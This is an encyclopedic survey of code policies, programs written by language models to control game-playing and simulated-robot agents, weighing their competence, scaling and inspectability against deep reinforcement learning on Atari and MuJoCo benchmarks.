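# Can code policies written by language models scale as inspectable autonomous agents?

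## Code policies and the argument for them

A code policy is a computer program that chooses the actions of an autonomous agent, such as a game player or a robot controller. A language model writes the program, which replaces the trained neural network that many such agents use. Code policies are attractive because people can read them. Nobody can yet read a large neural network in the same way, so its makers learn what it will do mainly by trying it out. In 2026, several researchers found that programs written by language models could match or beat trained networks on some standard test tasks. People have long hoped for capable agents whose decision rules they could check before the agents act, and these results make that hope look more practical.

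### Agents, rewards and trained networks

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how machines can learn to act by trial and error. In the Atari game Breakout, for example, a player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. The *agent* is whatever moves the paddle, and the *environment* is the game. At each time step the agent receives an *observation*, such as the screen image, and picks an *action* (left, right or stay). The environment then returns a new observation and a numerical *reward*, which in Breakout is the points for any brick just broken. An *episode* is one complete game. The *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions; the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) writes it as π(u | x), a mapping from the state x to the action u. A good policy collects as much reward as possible over the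 whole episode, which is hard because the reward for a good move may arrive long after the move.

Deep reinforcement learning (deep RL) uses a neural network as the policy and adjusts the network's weights to increase the reward. Two deep RL algorithms are the usual baselines for code policies. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) collects a batch of experience with the current network, then makes the actions that turned out better than expected more likely and the others less likely. It limits how far each batch can change the policy, because a single large update can ruin a working network. SAC (soft actor-critic) stores past experience and uses it to train a second network, which estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. It also gives the policy a bonus for staying somewhat random, so that it keeps exploring. Researchers use SAC mostly for continuous actions, such as the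 torque on a robot's joint.

Such training produces a long list of numbers. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) trained a network to drive a simulated racing car. The network had three layers of 600 units each. If those layers are fully connected, there are about 720,000 weights between them alone. No single weight represents "brake before the bend", and the best verification tools then available could not check the network in a reasonable time. *Encore* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, says the behaviour of a network trained by imitation "cannot be read, audited, or edited". That is a little strong, since interpretability researchers can recover parts of what some networks compute, but it is a fair description of the starting position.

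### A policy in eleven lines

Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, a Google DeepMind paper on game-playing agents, replace the network with what they call a code policy: a function, for instance in Python, that maps observations to actions and may keep a memory between steps. In the strict sense, a code policy also has no trained neural network inside it. Jiayi Weng (2026), in *Learning Beyond Gradients*, had a coding agent write one for Breakout, and a much simplified version of its core looks like this:

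```python
def act(ball_x, ball_y, vx, vy, paddle_x, paddle_y):
    if vy > 0:                                  # the ball is falling
        steps = (paddle_y - ball_y) / vy        # time until it reaches the paddle
        target = reflect(ball_x + vx * steps)   # landing point, after wall bounces
    else:
        target = ball_x                         # the ball is rising: stay below it
    if target > paddle_x + 3:
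        return RIGHT
    if target < paddle_x - 3:
        return LEFT
    return STAY
```

Suppose the ball is at x = 80, y = 100 and moves 2 pixels right and 4 pixels down per step, while the paddle is at x = 95 on the line y = 180. The ball will reach that line in 20 steps, at x = 120, so the program moves the paddle right. A reader can do this calculation for any position, including positions that never came up in testing. The reader can also see that the code never refers to the bricks, so nothing in it steers the ball towards the ones that remain.

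The function is given the ball's position, so other code has to find the ball first, by looking for its colour in the image or reading the game's memory. This is easy in Breakout, but locating objects in a photograph of a cluttered kitchen is the larger part of the problem.

### How a coding agent improves a policy

A coding agent is a language model with tools for editing files and running code, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code. Weng calls it *heuristic learning* when such an agent improves a policy by editing the policy's code in response to feedback, without changing any model's weights. A plain request for a strategy that solves Breakout gave a mediocre result, and the fault could not be identified from the low score alone. It could have been in the meaning of the actions, the code that locates the ball, the scoring set-up or the strategy itself. So Weng asked Codex to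 maintain a whole cycle of work.

The agent begins the cycle by trying each action and recording what changes on the screen. It then writes detectors that turn the raw observation into quantities such as the ball's position, and a policy that uses them. It runs full episodes and logs every score with the settings that produced it. When the score stalls, it reviews the video and the last few dozen steps to find out what went wrong, edits the code, and runs the episodes again. It occasionally simplifies the program and checks that it still succeeds where it did before. This process revealed the omission in the eleven lines above. The paddle kept returning the ball along a repeating path that touched no bricks, so Codex added a rule that aims the ball slightly off course after a long spell without reward.

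*Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a more delicate revision. Its coding agent, Codex with the model gpt-6-astra, could read each environment's source code and test its drafts there. In one task, BipedalWalker, a two-legged simulated robot must walk without falling. In an early version, the robot's torso moved ahead of the supporting foot before the next step, and the robot fell over. The agent traced the falls to two rules that waited for the robot to reach a forward speed of 0.29, and it lowered both thresholds to 0.22. This allowed the supporting knee's target angle to rise sooner and the robot to switch legs earlier. In the run illustrated in the paper, the robot stayed upright for the full 1,600 time steps.

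Anyone can see that one number changed there, in two places. But a reader would have to run the simulation to find out why 0.22 keeps the robot on its feet, because that depends on the robot's physics. Zhang and colleagues scored the programs separately, on random seeds that the agent had not used, and withheld those scores from the agent. During scoring, the programs ran without further calls to a language model.

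### Three arrangements under one name

Researchers use "code policy" and "code as policy" for arrangements that give a reader very different amounts of information.

The simplest kind of code policy is a fixed program of rules, like the paddle controller. Zhang and colleagues print one that controls units in the strategy game StarCraft. A ranged unit retreats when the nearest visible close-combat enemy comes within 2.8 map units, or within 5.7 if the unit fired fewer than four steps ago. Otherwise it attacks whatever is in range. The program's text contains the whole decision rule, so a patient reader can work out what each unit will do.

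A fixed program can also plan, using a method called model-predictive control (MPC). At every step it simulates many short sequences of actions, scores the results, takes the first action of the best sequence and starts again. Weng's controller for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, began as a rhythmic gait in fixed rules and ended as a planner that tests dozens of small corrections to the gait before each move. A reader can learn from the code what the planner tries to maximise and how it searches, but has to run the simulator too to predict its actions. MPC also needs a reliable simulator, which games and test suites provide but the physical world mostly does not.

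Rule programs and planners are both *fixed code policies*, meaning they are complete before deployment. Under *run-time authoring*, a language model keeps writing new programs during the task, as in Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft. Each program may be short and clear, but an inspector can't read programs that haven't been written yet. To predict what the agent will do later, the inspector has to evaluate the language model itself, which is a very large neural network.

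Some systems combine code with learned models. *HarnessPAI* (2026) describes a robot system in which code organises and checks the work of a learned action model. The stated reason is that hand-coded control may cope badly when contacts between objects differ from what the program assumes. Such a system has readable parts, but it is not a code policy in the strict sense.

### Where the idea came from

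Programs were used as policies before language models could write code. Verma and colleagues trained their racing network in 2018 to help them find a short program that could drive the same car. They searched for this program within a hand-written template, which they called a sketch. The sketch allowed if-statements that switch between PID controllers, which are standard engineering devices that correct an error based on its present size, its recent total and its rate of change. The search was for the program whose outputs were closest to the network's. After each round, the candidate program drove a lap, and the network supplied the action it would have taken at every point along the way, including points that only a bad driver would reach.

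The acceleration policy fits on three lines and uses two of the car's 29 sensors. It sets the target engine speed, on a scale from 0 to 1, to 0.44 if the car is almost exactly on the centre line and to 0.40 otherwise. The program is readable but slower than the network. Its lap time was 61.6 seconds against the network's 54.3 on the easier of two tracks (13 per cent longer), and 159 seconds against 110 on the harder one (45 per cent longer). However, on four unfamiliar tracks the programs finished the race, while the networks crashed every time.

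Verma and colleagues also proved properties of the program automatically, for example that nearly steady engine readings never lead to a jump of more than 0.49 in the acceleration command. A second proof showed that the command stays between about −55 and 53, but they conceded that this bound was not very useful because the simulator cuts off extreme values anyway. The method still depended on the network. Without it, the search found a program that needed over two minutes a lap on the easier track, and none that could finish on the harder one within the twelve-hour limit.

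Language models offered another source of programs. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Code as Policies*, showed a code-writing model a few robot commands paired with suitable code, gave it a new command, and ran the code it wrote. The model turned a command to move right until the robot sees an apple into a two-line loop. In simulated table-top tests with unfamiliar objects and instructions, the method completed 80 per cent of multi-step tasks, while a network trained on 30,000 demonstrations completed none. The network did better on spatial tasks of a familiar type, completing 97 per cent compared with the method's 89 per cent.

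The programs could be so short because a neural object detector and ready-made functions did the difficult work of finding the apple and moving the robot. Liang and colleagues say that both limit what the method can do, and that it tends to fail on commands much longer or more complex than the examples, such as "build a house with the blocks". The method is also an early and simple case of run-time authoring, since the model writes a new program for every command.

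Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search*, combined a language model with the older search methods in a system called LLM-GS. Its main setting is Karel, a toy programming language for a robot on a grid, with five actions and five yes-or-no sensors. GPT-4 writes a first batch of programs in Python, a converter turns them into Karel, and a search procedure swaps pieces of the best ones and keeps whatever scores higher. In the DoorKey task, the robot must pick up a marker in one room, which opens the way to a second room, and put it down on another marker there. GPT-4 identified the two stages from the start, but its programs navigated poorly and the first batch earned about half the available reward. The search fixed them within roughly 500,000 trial programs, while most of the earlier search methods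 were still near half the reward after a million.

These were small problems. The ten main tasks used grids from 8 by 8 to 14 by 22 cells, and no program could exceed 44 tokens (the words and brackets of the language). An expert had to design the language and explain it to the model. The method was compared with other ways of searching for programs, but not with deep RL. In a side experiment, GPT-4 revised its own DoorKey programs without the search, and improvement stopped within two rounds, even when it could see a trace of what the robot had done. That result has dated quickly. The coding agents of 2026 do this kind of revision themselves, which is the main reason that code policies now deserve a harder test than Karel.

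### The argument in four premises

The case for code policies as a route to safe and capable agents rests on four claims.

1. *Competence.* Programs can match learned policies on the same tasks.
2. *Scaling.* They still match them as tasks become longer, more varied and harder to perceive.
3. *Inspectability.* The programs stay understandable, so that a person with suitable tools can read the decision rule and correctly predict what it will do in new situations.
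4. *Safety value.* Understanding the program goes far towards making the agent safe.

There is already evidence that code policies can be competent. Programs from Zhang and colleagues outscored model-free deep RL methods in 15 of 16 tasks where the coding agent could try out its drafts. They did worse at walking and hand manipulation when the agent had only a fixed set of recordings to work from. If code policies prove less competent on a wider range of tasks, developers will go on deploying networks, and the readability of code will matter to few people. If code policies don't scale, they will be useful in games and simple machines, but the agents that cause most concern will still be networks.

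A policy written as code is not necessarily inspectable. A program can grow until nobody can follow it, and people then have to test it from outside, much as they would a neural network. The safety premise can fail even for a program that people understand completely, because harm may come from a badly specified goal, a neural detector that gives the program incorrect positions, or the language model that writes the next version.

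The four claims also have to hold for the same program. A readable program for a small task and a strong but unreadable one for a large task would not be enough, even if each claim held for at least one of them. The claims are hard to satisfy together. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which builds readable programs for scheduling problems, reports that deeper programs make stronger policies but that "large programs are hard for humans to understand", so its experiments limit programs to a depth of four.

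## What it means to match deep reinforcement learning on video games

Most of the evidence that programs can match learned policies comes from old video games. Games take little compute to run, they score play automatically, and there are years of deep RL results to compare against. *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts how a network called DQN (deep Q-network) learned to play Atari games from raw screen pixels in 2013. By 2026, a coding agent had written programs whose median score across 57 Atari games was close to that of PPO, a deep RL algorithm. How much that result means depends on what counts as a match and whether PPO is the right baseline.

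### Four senses of "competitive"

A code policy can be competitive with deep RL in one sense and far behind in another. *Final score* is how well the finished policy plays, regardless of the resources used to make it. *Sample efficiency* is how few interactions with the game a method needs to reach a given score, which matters most when interactions are slow or expensive, as on a physical robot. *Total compute* is all the computation used to produce the policy, including the language model's. *Prior knowledge* is the information a method starts with before any play. PPO usually starts from random weights, while a language model has probably been trained on text about the game and may also get hints from its users.

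The competence premise depends only on the final score. If a readable program plays as well as a network, people can check it before it acts, no matter how it was produced. The other three senses of matching are relevant to whether developers will choose code and whether success in famous games will carry over to tasks nobody has written about.

### Scoring against a human

A perfect result is 21 points in Pong and 864 in Breakout, so an average of raw scores would mean little. Researchers instead put each game on a scale where random play is 0 and a reference human is 1. The formula, as *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) gives it, is:

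human-normalised score = (score − random) / (human − random)

*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists Breakout scores of 1.7 for random play and 30.5 for the reference human. An agent that scores 387 therefore has a human-normalized score of (387 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7), or about 13.4. A perfect score of 864 normalizes to 29.9.

An agent's normalised score can be far above 1 in a game like Breakout, where the reference human earned less than 4 per cent of the available points. One such game can dominate an average, so researchers often report the median across games. A median of 0.83 means that in half of the games the agent covered at least 83 per cent of the gap between random play and the human's score, but it does not show how badly the agent did in its worst games.

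### From miniature games to full-size ones

In *From Code to Play*, Eberhardinger, Goodman and colleagues (2024) asked 11 language models to write Python policies for five miniature Atari games. Each game takes place on a ten-by-ten grid, and the researchers described the contents of every cell in words, so the programs didn't need to process images. In each search, a model wrote a program and revised it based on its score, for up to ten rounds. The researchers ran ten searches for each model on each game and kept the best program.

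The best Breakout program, written by OpenAI's o1-mini, simulated the ball's path down to the paddle's row and scored 21.8, more than any of the published RL baselines for that game. In the other games, the best programs were comparable with some of the baselines. Seaquest was harder because the player has to collect six divers and bring them to the surface while fighting off enemies. Its best program scored only 5.7.

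Those are the best results from ten searches, and the typical program was much weaker. The ten Breakout programs from o1-mini averaged 8.6. For Space Invaders, GPT-4o mini wrote the second-best program, which scored 27.5, but its ten programs averaged 7.0. Eberhardinger and colleagues suggest that the high score may be due to chance.

Kuang, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization*, moved to three full-size Atari games. Their programs did not read the screen either. A tool called OCAtari turned each image into a list of objects with positions, sizes and velocities. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then revised the program over 20 rounds. The scores and training times were:

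| Game | Code policy | DQN | PPO | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 (43 min) | 20 (10 h 6 min) | 19 (2 h 24 min) | 14.6 |
| Breakout | 353 (1 h 31 min) | 302 (26 h 54 min) | 443 (3 h 8 min) | 30.5 |
| Space Invaders | 1,200 (36 min) | 1,383 (26 h 52 min) | 939 (5 h 39 min) | 1,668.7 |

The code policies match the two networks on final score. Their advantage in time depends heavily on engineering, although it looks more impressive than the scores. The DQN and PPO runs used eight copies of the game at once, and Kuang and colleagues point out that a well-optimised deep RL system with 32 copies reaches about 450 in Breakout in 33 minutes.

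The programs also had a lot of human help. For Breakout, the researchers divided the policy into functions for predicting the ball's path, choosing a target and moving the paddle. In comments in the starting code, they gave the points for each row of bricks and explained why digging a tunnel through the wall is a good strategy: it lets the ball bounce among the valuable bricks at the top. The model inferred some details without this help, such as the position of the right-hand wall at x = 152, where a ball had reversed direction.

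### Weng's 342 unattended runs

The largest test so far is in *Learning Beyond Gradients*. Weng gave Codex, running gpt-5.4, the same written instructions for each of 57 Atari games and offered no hints along the way. In half of the runs the program could use only the screen image, and in the other half it could also read the console's memory. With three repeats of each game and input setting, there were 57 × 2 × 3 = 342 runs.

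The instructions forbade Codex from training a neural network or reading a game's source code. Every step counted towards the total, including those Codex used to test what the buttons did. Each run had a budget of 20 million frames, and Codex was told not to stop early just because the score had levelled off. After every new best score, it had to simplify the code and check that the score held up.

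After about 1 million steps, the code policies had a median human-normalised score of 0.32 when they used the screen and 0.26 when they used the memory, both clearly above two standard implementations of PPO, OpenAI's PPO2 and CleanRL's. PPO had caught up by around 10 million steps, when the code policies scored 0.81 (screen) and 0.59 (memory), against roughly 0.88 for PPO2 and 0.92 for CleanRL. In the final comparison, which uses the better kind of input for each game, the medians were 0.83 for the code policies, 0.80 for PPO2 and 0.98 for CleanRL.

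PPO2's median is lower in the final comparison than at 10 million steps, presumably because the two comparisons combine the scores differently. A gap of a few hundredths between these medians therefore means little. It is safer to conclude that the code policies learned faster at first and ended up in the same range as PPO.

Access to the console's memory did not help, even though it holds the positions of all the objects, because the bytes have no labels. In Breakout, Codex had to find the ball and paddle by their colours on the screen before it could work out which of the 128 bytes tracked them.

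### The best single run

Weng also reports a median of 1.18, higher than either version of PPO, using the best of the six runs for each game. Choosing the best run inflates the figure, because its score is usually due partly to luck.

If six runs of a game produce equally good programs, and chance alone scatters their scores around 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.30, the best of the six scores will be about 1.18 on average. (The standard deviation is invented to show how large the effect can be.) Some of Weng's runs surely did find better programs, and a developer can make six attempts and deploy the best one, but has to score it again in fresh games to learn how good it is. A fair comparison would also let PPO keep its best run out of six. The figure of 0.83 has a milder form of the same problem, because Weng picked the better kind of input for each game after seeing the results.

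*Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026) relies even more on selection. It tested six Atari games with a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which received lists of objects and rewrote its program after each of 20 episodes. Each run's result is the score of its single best episode, and 72 per cent of all episodes scored below the best that their run had already achieved. By this measure, the code policies beat PPO on Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby, and lost on Pong, Breakout and Freeway. The sample efficiency is still striking, since PPO had trained for 20 million steps and most of the code policies had used fewer than 60,000. In Pong, one edit raised the score from −8 to +18 by aiming the paddle at where the ball would be five steps later instead of at its current position.

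### Which games each side wins

In Weng's results, the code policies and PPO both play far above human level on Breakout, Krull, Double Dunk, Boxing and Demon Attack. The code policies are relatively strong on Asterix, James Bond, Centipede, Bowling, Skiing and Tennis. PPO is much stronger on Atlantis, Video Pinball, Up'n Down, Assault, Road Runner and Star Gunner.

Weng does not explain the pattern, but it may be partly due to how the two methods use rewards. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) compares PPO with several ways of searching for programs on 14 small games. PPO failed at Dodgeball, where the player must pick up a ball, throw it and hit a moving target before any reward arrives. An agent that starts with random moves almost never gets that far, so it has nothing to learn from. The program searches avoided this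 difficulty by scoring each candidate on complete games. PPO did well in a game that rewards pressing a button as fast as possible. The programs used the same strategy, but the language they were written in did not let them press the button as often.

This would explain why PPO does so well in shooting games such as Atlantis and Assault, which reward the player every few seconds. It can't fully explain the results, because Demon Attack is also a shooting game and the code policies play it very well.

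### Breakout from 387 to 864

Weng's separate, more closely supervised work on Breakout shows which changes raised the score. Codex's first program scored 99. After a total of about 43,000 steps, a later version returned the ball reliably and scored 387, but the ball got stuck in a repeating path. The rule that knocks the ball off course raised the score to 507. After 1,024 steps without reward, this rule shifts the paddle's target by up to 12 pixels, alternating between left and right.

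The program next failed on fast balls that were already low on the screen. It aimed too far ahead of them, so the paddle drifted out of position. Codex changed the rule so that the paddle aims only three steps ahead of these balls. This raised the score from 507 to 839, the largest gain of the series.

The last 25 points took more work, and many of the edits that Codex tried did nothing. The useful ones apply after 432 points, when a second wall of bricks has replaced the first. At that stage, the sideways shift that broke the repeating paths sometimes pulled the paddle away just before the ball arrived, so Codex made the shift fade out over the last eight steps before contact. Codex also corrected the paddle's estimated position by two pixels, because the paddle responds to each command one step late. The program then scored 864, the maximum, in all three episodes. Weng's published commands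 also raise the episode limit from 27,000 steps to 108,000 between the 839 and 864 versions, so the extra time may account for some of the gain.

All of these versions read the ball's position from the game's memory. Codex then replaced that part with code that finds the ball on the screen, and the new program reached a score of 864 within seven episodes and about 14,500 steps. Weng warns against treating this as the amount of play needed to learn Breakout from images, because the strategy was already complete.

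### A first-person game

VizDoom, a test environment built on the shooting game Doom, shows a three-dimensional scene from the player's viewpoint, whereas Breakout's picture is flat and simple. Weng's program for VizDoom's Battle task finds pixels in certain colour ranges and groups neighbouring ones into blobs, which it treats as possible enemies or supplies. It uses large dark areas to help tell walls from doorways. It also reads a few numbers that the game provides, such as the player's health and ammunition. The program attacks when it detects a monster, searches for supplies when health or ammunition runs low, and otherwise explores. Over ten games it averaged 557 points, with a lowest score of 440.

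The result shows that hand-written image processing can work with a first-person view if the important objects have distinctive colours. Weng gives no network's score for the same task, so the result doesn't show a match with deep RL. A simpler VizDoom task, collecting a medical kit at the right moment, gives some idea of how much the score drops when a program has to find objects on the screen. A program with direct information about the objects averaged about 1.01. The version that had to find the kit on the screen averaged 0.94, but scored only 0.29 in its worst game.

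### Montezuma's Revenge

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player climbs and jumps through a maze of rooms, avoids deadly traps and collects keys to open doors. Points are rare. Lintunen and Machado (2026) estimate in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* that just reaching the first key takes about 70 decisions. To finish the first level, the player has to visit at least 15 of its 24 rooms.

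One of Weng's 342 runs scored 400 points, about 0.08 on the human-normalised scale. The program played back, in order, 86 *macro-actions*, which are stored sequences of button presses. The whole route took 1,769 steps from one starting seed. The program didn't use the screen as input, so it would walk into a skull that was in a different place.

Weng calls this a boundary case and doesn't present it as a general policy for the game. He thinks ordinary if-statements are a poor fit for such a task because the actions have to happen at the right moment and the player needs a way to get back to the plan after a mistake. He suggests that a better program would need reusable macro-actions, search and long-term memory. In an earlier attempt, Codex used search, which brought the character closer to the key but never earned a point.

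### Whether both sides played the same game

A memorised route can work only if the game responds exactly the same way every time. Researchers often make the game less predictable with *sticky actions*, which give it some chance at each step of repeating the previous action instead of the new one. The recommended probability is 0.25, which *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (2026) uses. Weng's 57-game test and Kuang and colleagues' experiments had sticky actions switched off.

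Suppose each of the 86 macro-actions uses a different button from the one before. With sticky actions on, the chance that all 85 changes happen on time would be 0.75 to the power of 85, or about one in 40 billion. The route's real chance of success would be higher, because many delays would do no harm, but the program could not correct the ones that did. Sticky actions should affect the Breakout controller much less, because it recalculates its target at every step. How far they would lower the code policies' median is unknown.

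Step counts are also hard to compare. For most deep RL agents, a step is one action that the game repeats for four frames, as *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026) defines it. Weng's programs chose a new action at every frame. If the PPO baselines followed the usual convention, their 10 million steps covered 40 million frames, or about 185 hours of play, while the same number of steps gave the code policies only 46 hours. In that case, the code policies needed less playing time relative to PPO than Weng's comparison suggests. But they could also react four times as often, which helps when a paddle has to stop within a few pixels of the right place. A clean comparison would use the same frame skip for both.

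Total compute is harder to judge. Weng says that his comparison leaves out the compute the coding agent uses to read logs, write code and watch videos. Ahmed and colleagues report that their method used 120 calls to the language model and 487,000 tokens for the six games. However, neither they nor Weng give a figure that can be compared with the compute needed to train a network. The finished program takes little compute to run. In Ahmed and colleagues' measurements, it chose an action in 11 microseconds, while the PPO network took 77.

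The language model also had information about the games from its training. Over several decades, players and programmers have published strategy guides for Atari games, and even maps of the games' memory. Weng could forbid Codex to read the source code, but he couldn't remove what it had learned from such material. Ahmed and colleagues did not tell their model the aim of each game, but object names such as "ball" and "player" reveal a good deal about it.

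The few tests on less familiar problems give mixed results. Eberhardinger and colleagues invented a task in which a spaceship has to stop on a target, and adjusted its physics to make it difficult. None of the 11 models wrote a program that succeeded in all five trials, even with strong hints about the method. Those models are now old, and the task also requires planning, so the failure may have little to do with familiarity. Ahmed and colleagues had their model write controllers for the ordinary version of Flappy Bird, then changed the physics in eight ways. All three controllers still worked under four of the changes without any adjustment, including stronger gravity and a narrower gap. They failed when gravity pulled upwards, and changing the numbers in the code did not fix them. So the programs were more than memorised solutions to one exact game, but a real change in the rules required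 a new program. A stronger test would use games that appeared after the model's training ended.

The language model's prior knowledge of the games does not undermine the competence premise, because a program's quality does not depend on where its ideas came from. But it weakens the claim about sample efficiency, since PPO has to learn from scratch that the ball matters, while the language model starts with that information.

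### The gap to stronger opponents

PPO is popular because it is simple and reliable, but it is not the strongest way to play Atari games. *Learning to Play* dates the first success in all 57 games to 2020. Clark, Evers and Hare (2025), in *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow*, write that PPO consistently performs worse than methods that reuse stored experience, such as MEME and Beyond the Rainbow (BTR). They list scores for every game after 200 million frames with sticky actions. Those scores give DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of the game and practises inside it, a median human-normalised score of about 8.3.

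The performance gap therefore depends on the baseline. The code policies' 0.83 is 0.15 below CleanRL's PPO and a tenth of DreamerV3's median. But DreamerV3 played at least ten times as many frames as any of Weng's runs. Code policies might keep improving with more time, though they gained little late in Weng's test, and a coding agent that has no new strategies to try will not necessarily benefit from more frames.

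In single games the gap can go either way, as the results on Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge show:

| Policy | Breakout | Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| Weng's code policies | 864 | 400 |
| BTR | 613 | 0 |
| DreamerV3 | 384 | 1,852 |
| MEME | 521 | 2,890 |
| Wayfarer | not tested | 4,187 |
| Reference human | 30.5 | 4,753 |

Wayfarer, Lintunen and Machado's own agent, learns longer behaviours, such as crossing a room or climbing down a ladder, and then chooses among them as if they were single actions. Its score in the table is the mean of five runs, and the median run scored 5,108, more than the reference human. All the networks in the table played with sticky actions on.

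Breakout suits code policies best because the whole strategy follows from the geometry of a bouncing ball, and none of the networks Clark and colleagues list comes near the maximum score. Skiing may also suit them. Weng counts it among the games where programs do relatively well, while DreamerV3 and Wayfarer both scored far below random play. In Montezuma's Revenge, which demands long exploration, Wayfarer reacted to what was on the screen and earned more than ten times as many points as the memorised route.

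## Programs that control simulated robots and fluids

A robot controller has to choose a number for every motor many times a second, whereas an Atari player picks from a short list of buttons. A small error in one of those numbers can tip the robot over. Such continuous actions are a harder test of the competence premise than Atari's buttons, because it is easier to reason in words about where a ball will land than about how much torque a knee needs. Results so far are mixed, and programs do best when their actions are simple movements or when they can run a simulator while they act.

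### Torques and hand movements

*When are LLM's sufficient policy optimizers for sequential RL tasks?* (Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill, 2026) tests a method called PromptPO on 19 environments. The language model, Gemini 3 Pro, receives a Python description of the observations, actions and reward function, but not of how the environment changes. It first writes a function that summarises an episode, because a total score gives few clues about what went wrong. It then writes ten candidate policies, which all run in the environment. The model sees the best policy and its results, writes a few sentences comparing it with earlier attempts, and uses that history to write the next ten.

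The environments were five randomly generated grid mazes, a maze for a rolling ball, six tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, four robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World collection, and three simulations of practical problems (insulin doses, pandemic restrictions and merging traffic). In 15 of the 19, the programs matched or beat the best deep RL algorithm tested. In 11, they needed less than a tenth as many interactions.

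In two of those 15 matches, PromptPO and deep RL both failed. These were grid mazes where the goal gave a reward only after the agent had visited two special cells in the right order, which neither method learned to do. The programs solved one of these mazes once the researchers explained the rule in the prompt.

All four losses were in MuJoCo, on Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Inverted Pendulum, where each action is a set of forces or torques. In Meta-World, an action is a small movement of the robot's hand, and existing software works out how the joints must move. For both, the model wrote *proportional controllers*, which issue a command proportional to the distance between the current position and a target. This works well for a hand, which should move left if the drawer handle is to its left. But the right torque for a leg depends on the other joints, the robot's speed and which feet are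 on the ground, so a simple target is not enough.

PromptPO's programs matched SAC on three Meta-World tasks with about a seventh of the interactions and beat it on the fourth. They lost on Inverted Pendulum, and Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill suggest that current language models have trouble with fine-grained control. But engineers have long balanced poles on carts with short formulas, so the loss probably reflects how PromptPO searches for programs rather than a limit on what programs can do.

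### A gait for Ant

Weng's work on Ant supports that reading, because his coding agent, Codex, got much further with joint torques. Ant is a four-legged robot with eight joints, and its score depends mainly on how far it runs. Weng told Codex to keep raising the score without training a neural network, but did not suggest a method.

Codex began with a rhythmic gait. An internal clock repeats a cycle, with the left and right legs half a cycle apart. The position in the cycle sets each joint's target angle, which rises and falls like a sine wave. The program applies a torque proportional to the difference between the target and the joint's measured angle. For example, if the target were 0.5, the measured angle 0.3 and the difference multiplied by 2, the command would be 0.4. Further terms correct the robot's heading and balance.

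The first version averaged about 2,292 points over five random seeds. Better steering and retuned settings raised this to 2,858. Codex then added faster waves to the basic sine wave so that the legs could follow a more complicated motion, and the score reached 3,162. A broad search over the settings did not reliably improve on that, so Codex added a planner.

### What the planner adds

The planner uses model-predictive control (MPC) and keeps the gait as its starting point. At every step of the real episode, the program does the following:

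1. It calculates the torques that the gait recommends.
2. It takes the unfinished part of its previous plan, which is a short sequence of small corrections to those torques.
3. It makes dozens of variations on this plan by adding random noise, and smooths each one so that the corrections don't jump about.
4. It runs every variation in its own copy of the MuJoCo simulator, a few steps into the future, and scores the results.
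5. It adds the first correction of the best sequence to the gait's torques and applies the total.
6. It observes where the robot ended up and starts again.

Weng's log shows how the score rose:

| Version of the program | Score | Environment steps used so far |
|---|---|---|
| First gait | 2,292 | 5,000 |
| Final gait without planning | 3,162 | 50,000 |
| Planner with 48 sequences of 8 steps | 3,965 | 67,000 |
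| Retuned planner | 4,871 | 79,000 |
| Planner that reuses its previous plan | 5,165 | 85,000 |
| Faster gait and larger corrections | 5,759 | 95,000 |

A later version averaged 6,006 over five episodes of 1,000 steps, with a lowest score of 5,777. Nearly half of that average came after Codex introduced the planner, but the planner doesn't account for the whole gain, because Codex also made the gait faster. Weng does not report how the final gait performs by itself, and it may be too fast to stay stable without the planner's corrections.

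Weng describes 6,000 as within the usual range for deep RL. However, a PPO policy chooses each action at run time with one pass through its network and no simulator, while Weng's program simulates 384 steps (48 sequences of 8) for every step it takes. Five episodes therefore involve about 1.9 million simulated steps, but Weng's count of environment steps rose by only 5,000 for that test, so the count is a poor measure of sample efficiency once the planner is running.

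The planner also has a nearly exact model of the simulated robot, which it would not have for a physical robot. A fairer comparison would let the PPO network use the planner too, with the network supplying the starting torques instead of the gait. For now, the Ant result shows that a program with a good simulator can match a network without one. Without the planner, the gait scored about half as much.

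Weng's program for HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional, two-legged runner, has a similar design. A rhythmic gait sets the basic motion, a planner uses a model to score short continuations of it, and a schedule changes the size of the leg swings in stages. The program averaged 11,837 over five episodes, which Weng says is also within the usual range for deep RL. He gives no score for the gait alone, so it is unknown how much the planner contributes.

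### The same robots with 128 episodes

*EvoPolicyGym* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 16 tasks, including Ant and HalfCheetah. Each agent had 128 episodes to improve a program. The researchers then used 16 hidden cases to pick the program's best version and scored that version on another 32. The best average scores were 606 on HalfCheetah and 990 on Ant, compared with −292 and −35 for random actions.

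These scores are far below Weng's, but the totals are comparable only if the episodes are equally long. Wang and colleagues use the standard versions of both tasks, which normally stop after 1,000 steps, though they don't state the length they used. If it was 1,000, their agents had up to 128,000 steps, more than Weng's Codex used on Ant, so a lack of practice would not explain the difference. Weng's agent could run a simulator locally, whereas these agents learned about the environment only from the episodes they submitted.

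The Ant scores are probably even weaker than they look. The standard reward includes one point for every step the robot stays upright, so a robot that stood still for 1,000 steps would earn nearly 1,000. Three of the four agents scored between 983 and 990, which suggests that their programs kept the robot upright but hardly made it walk.

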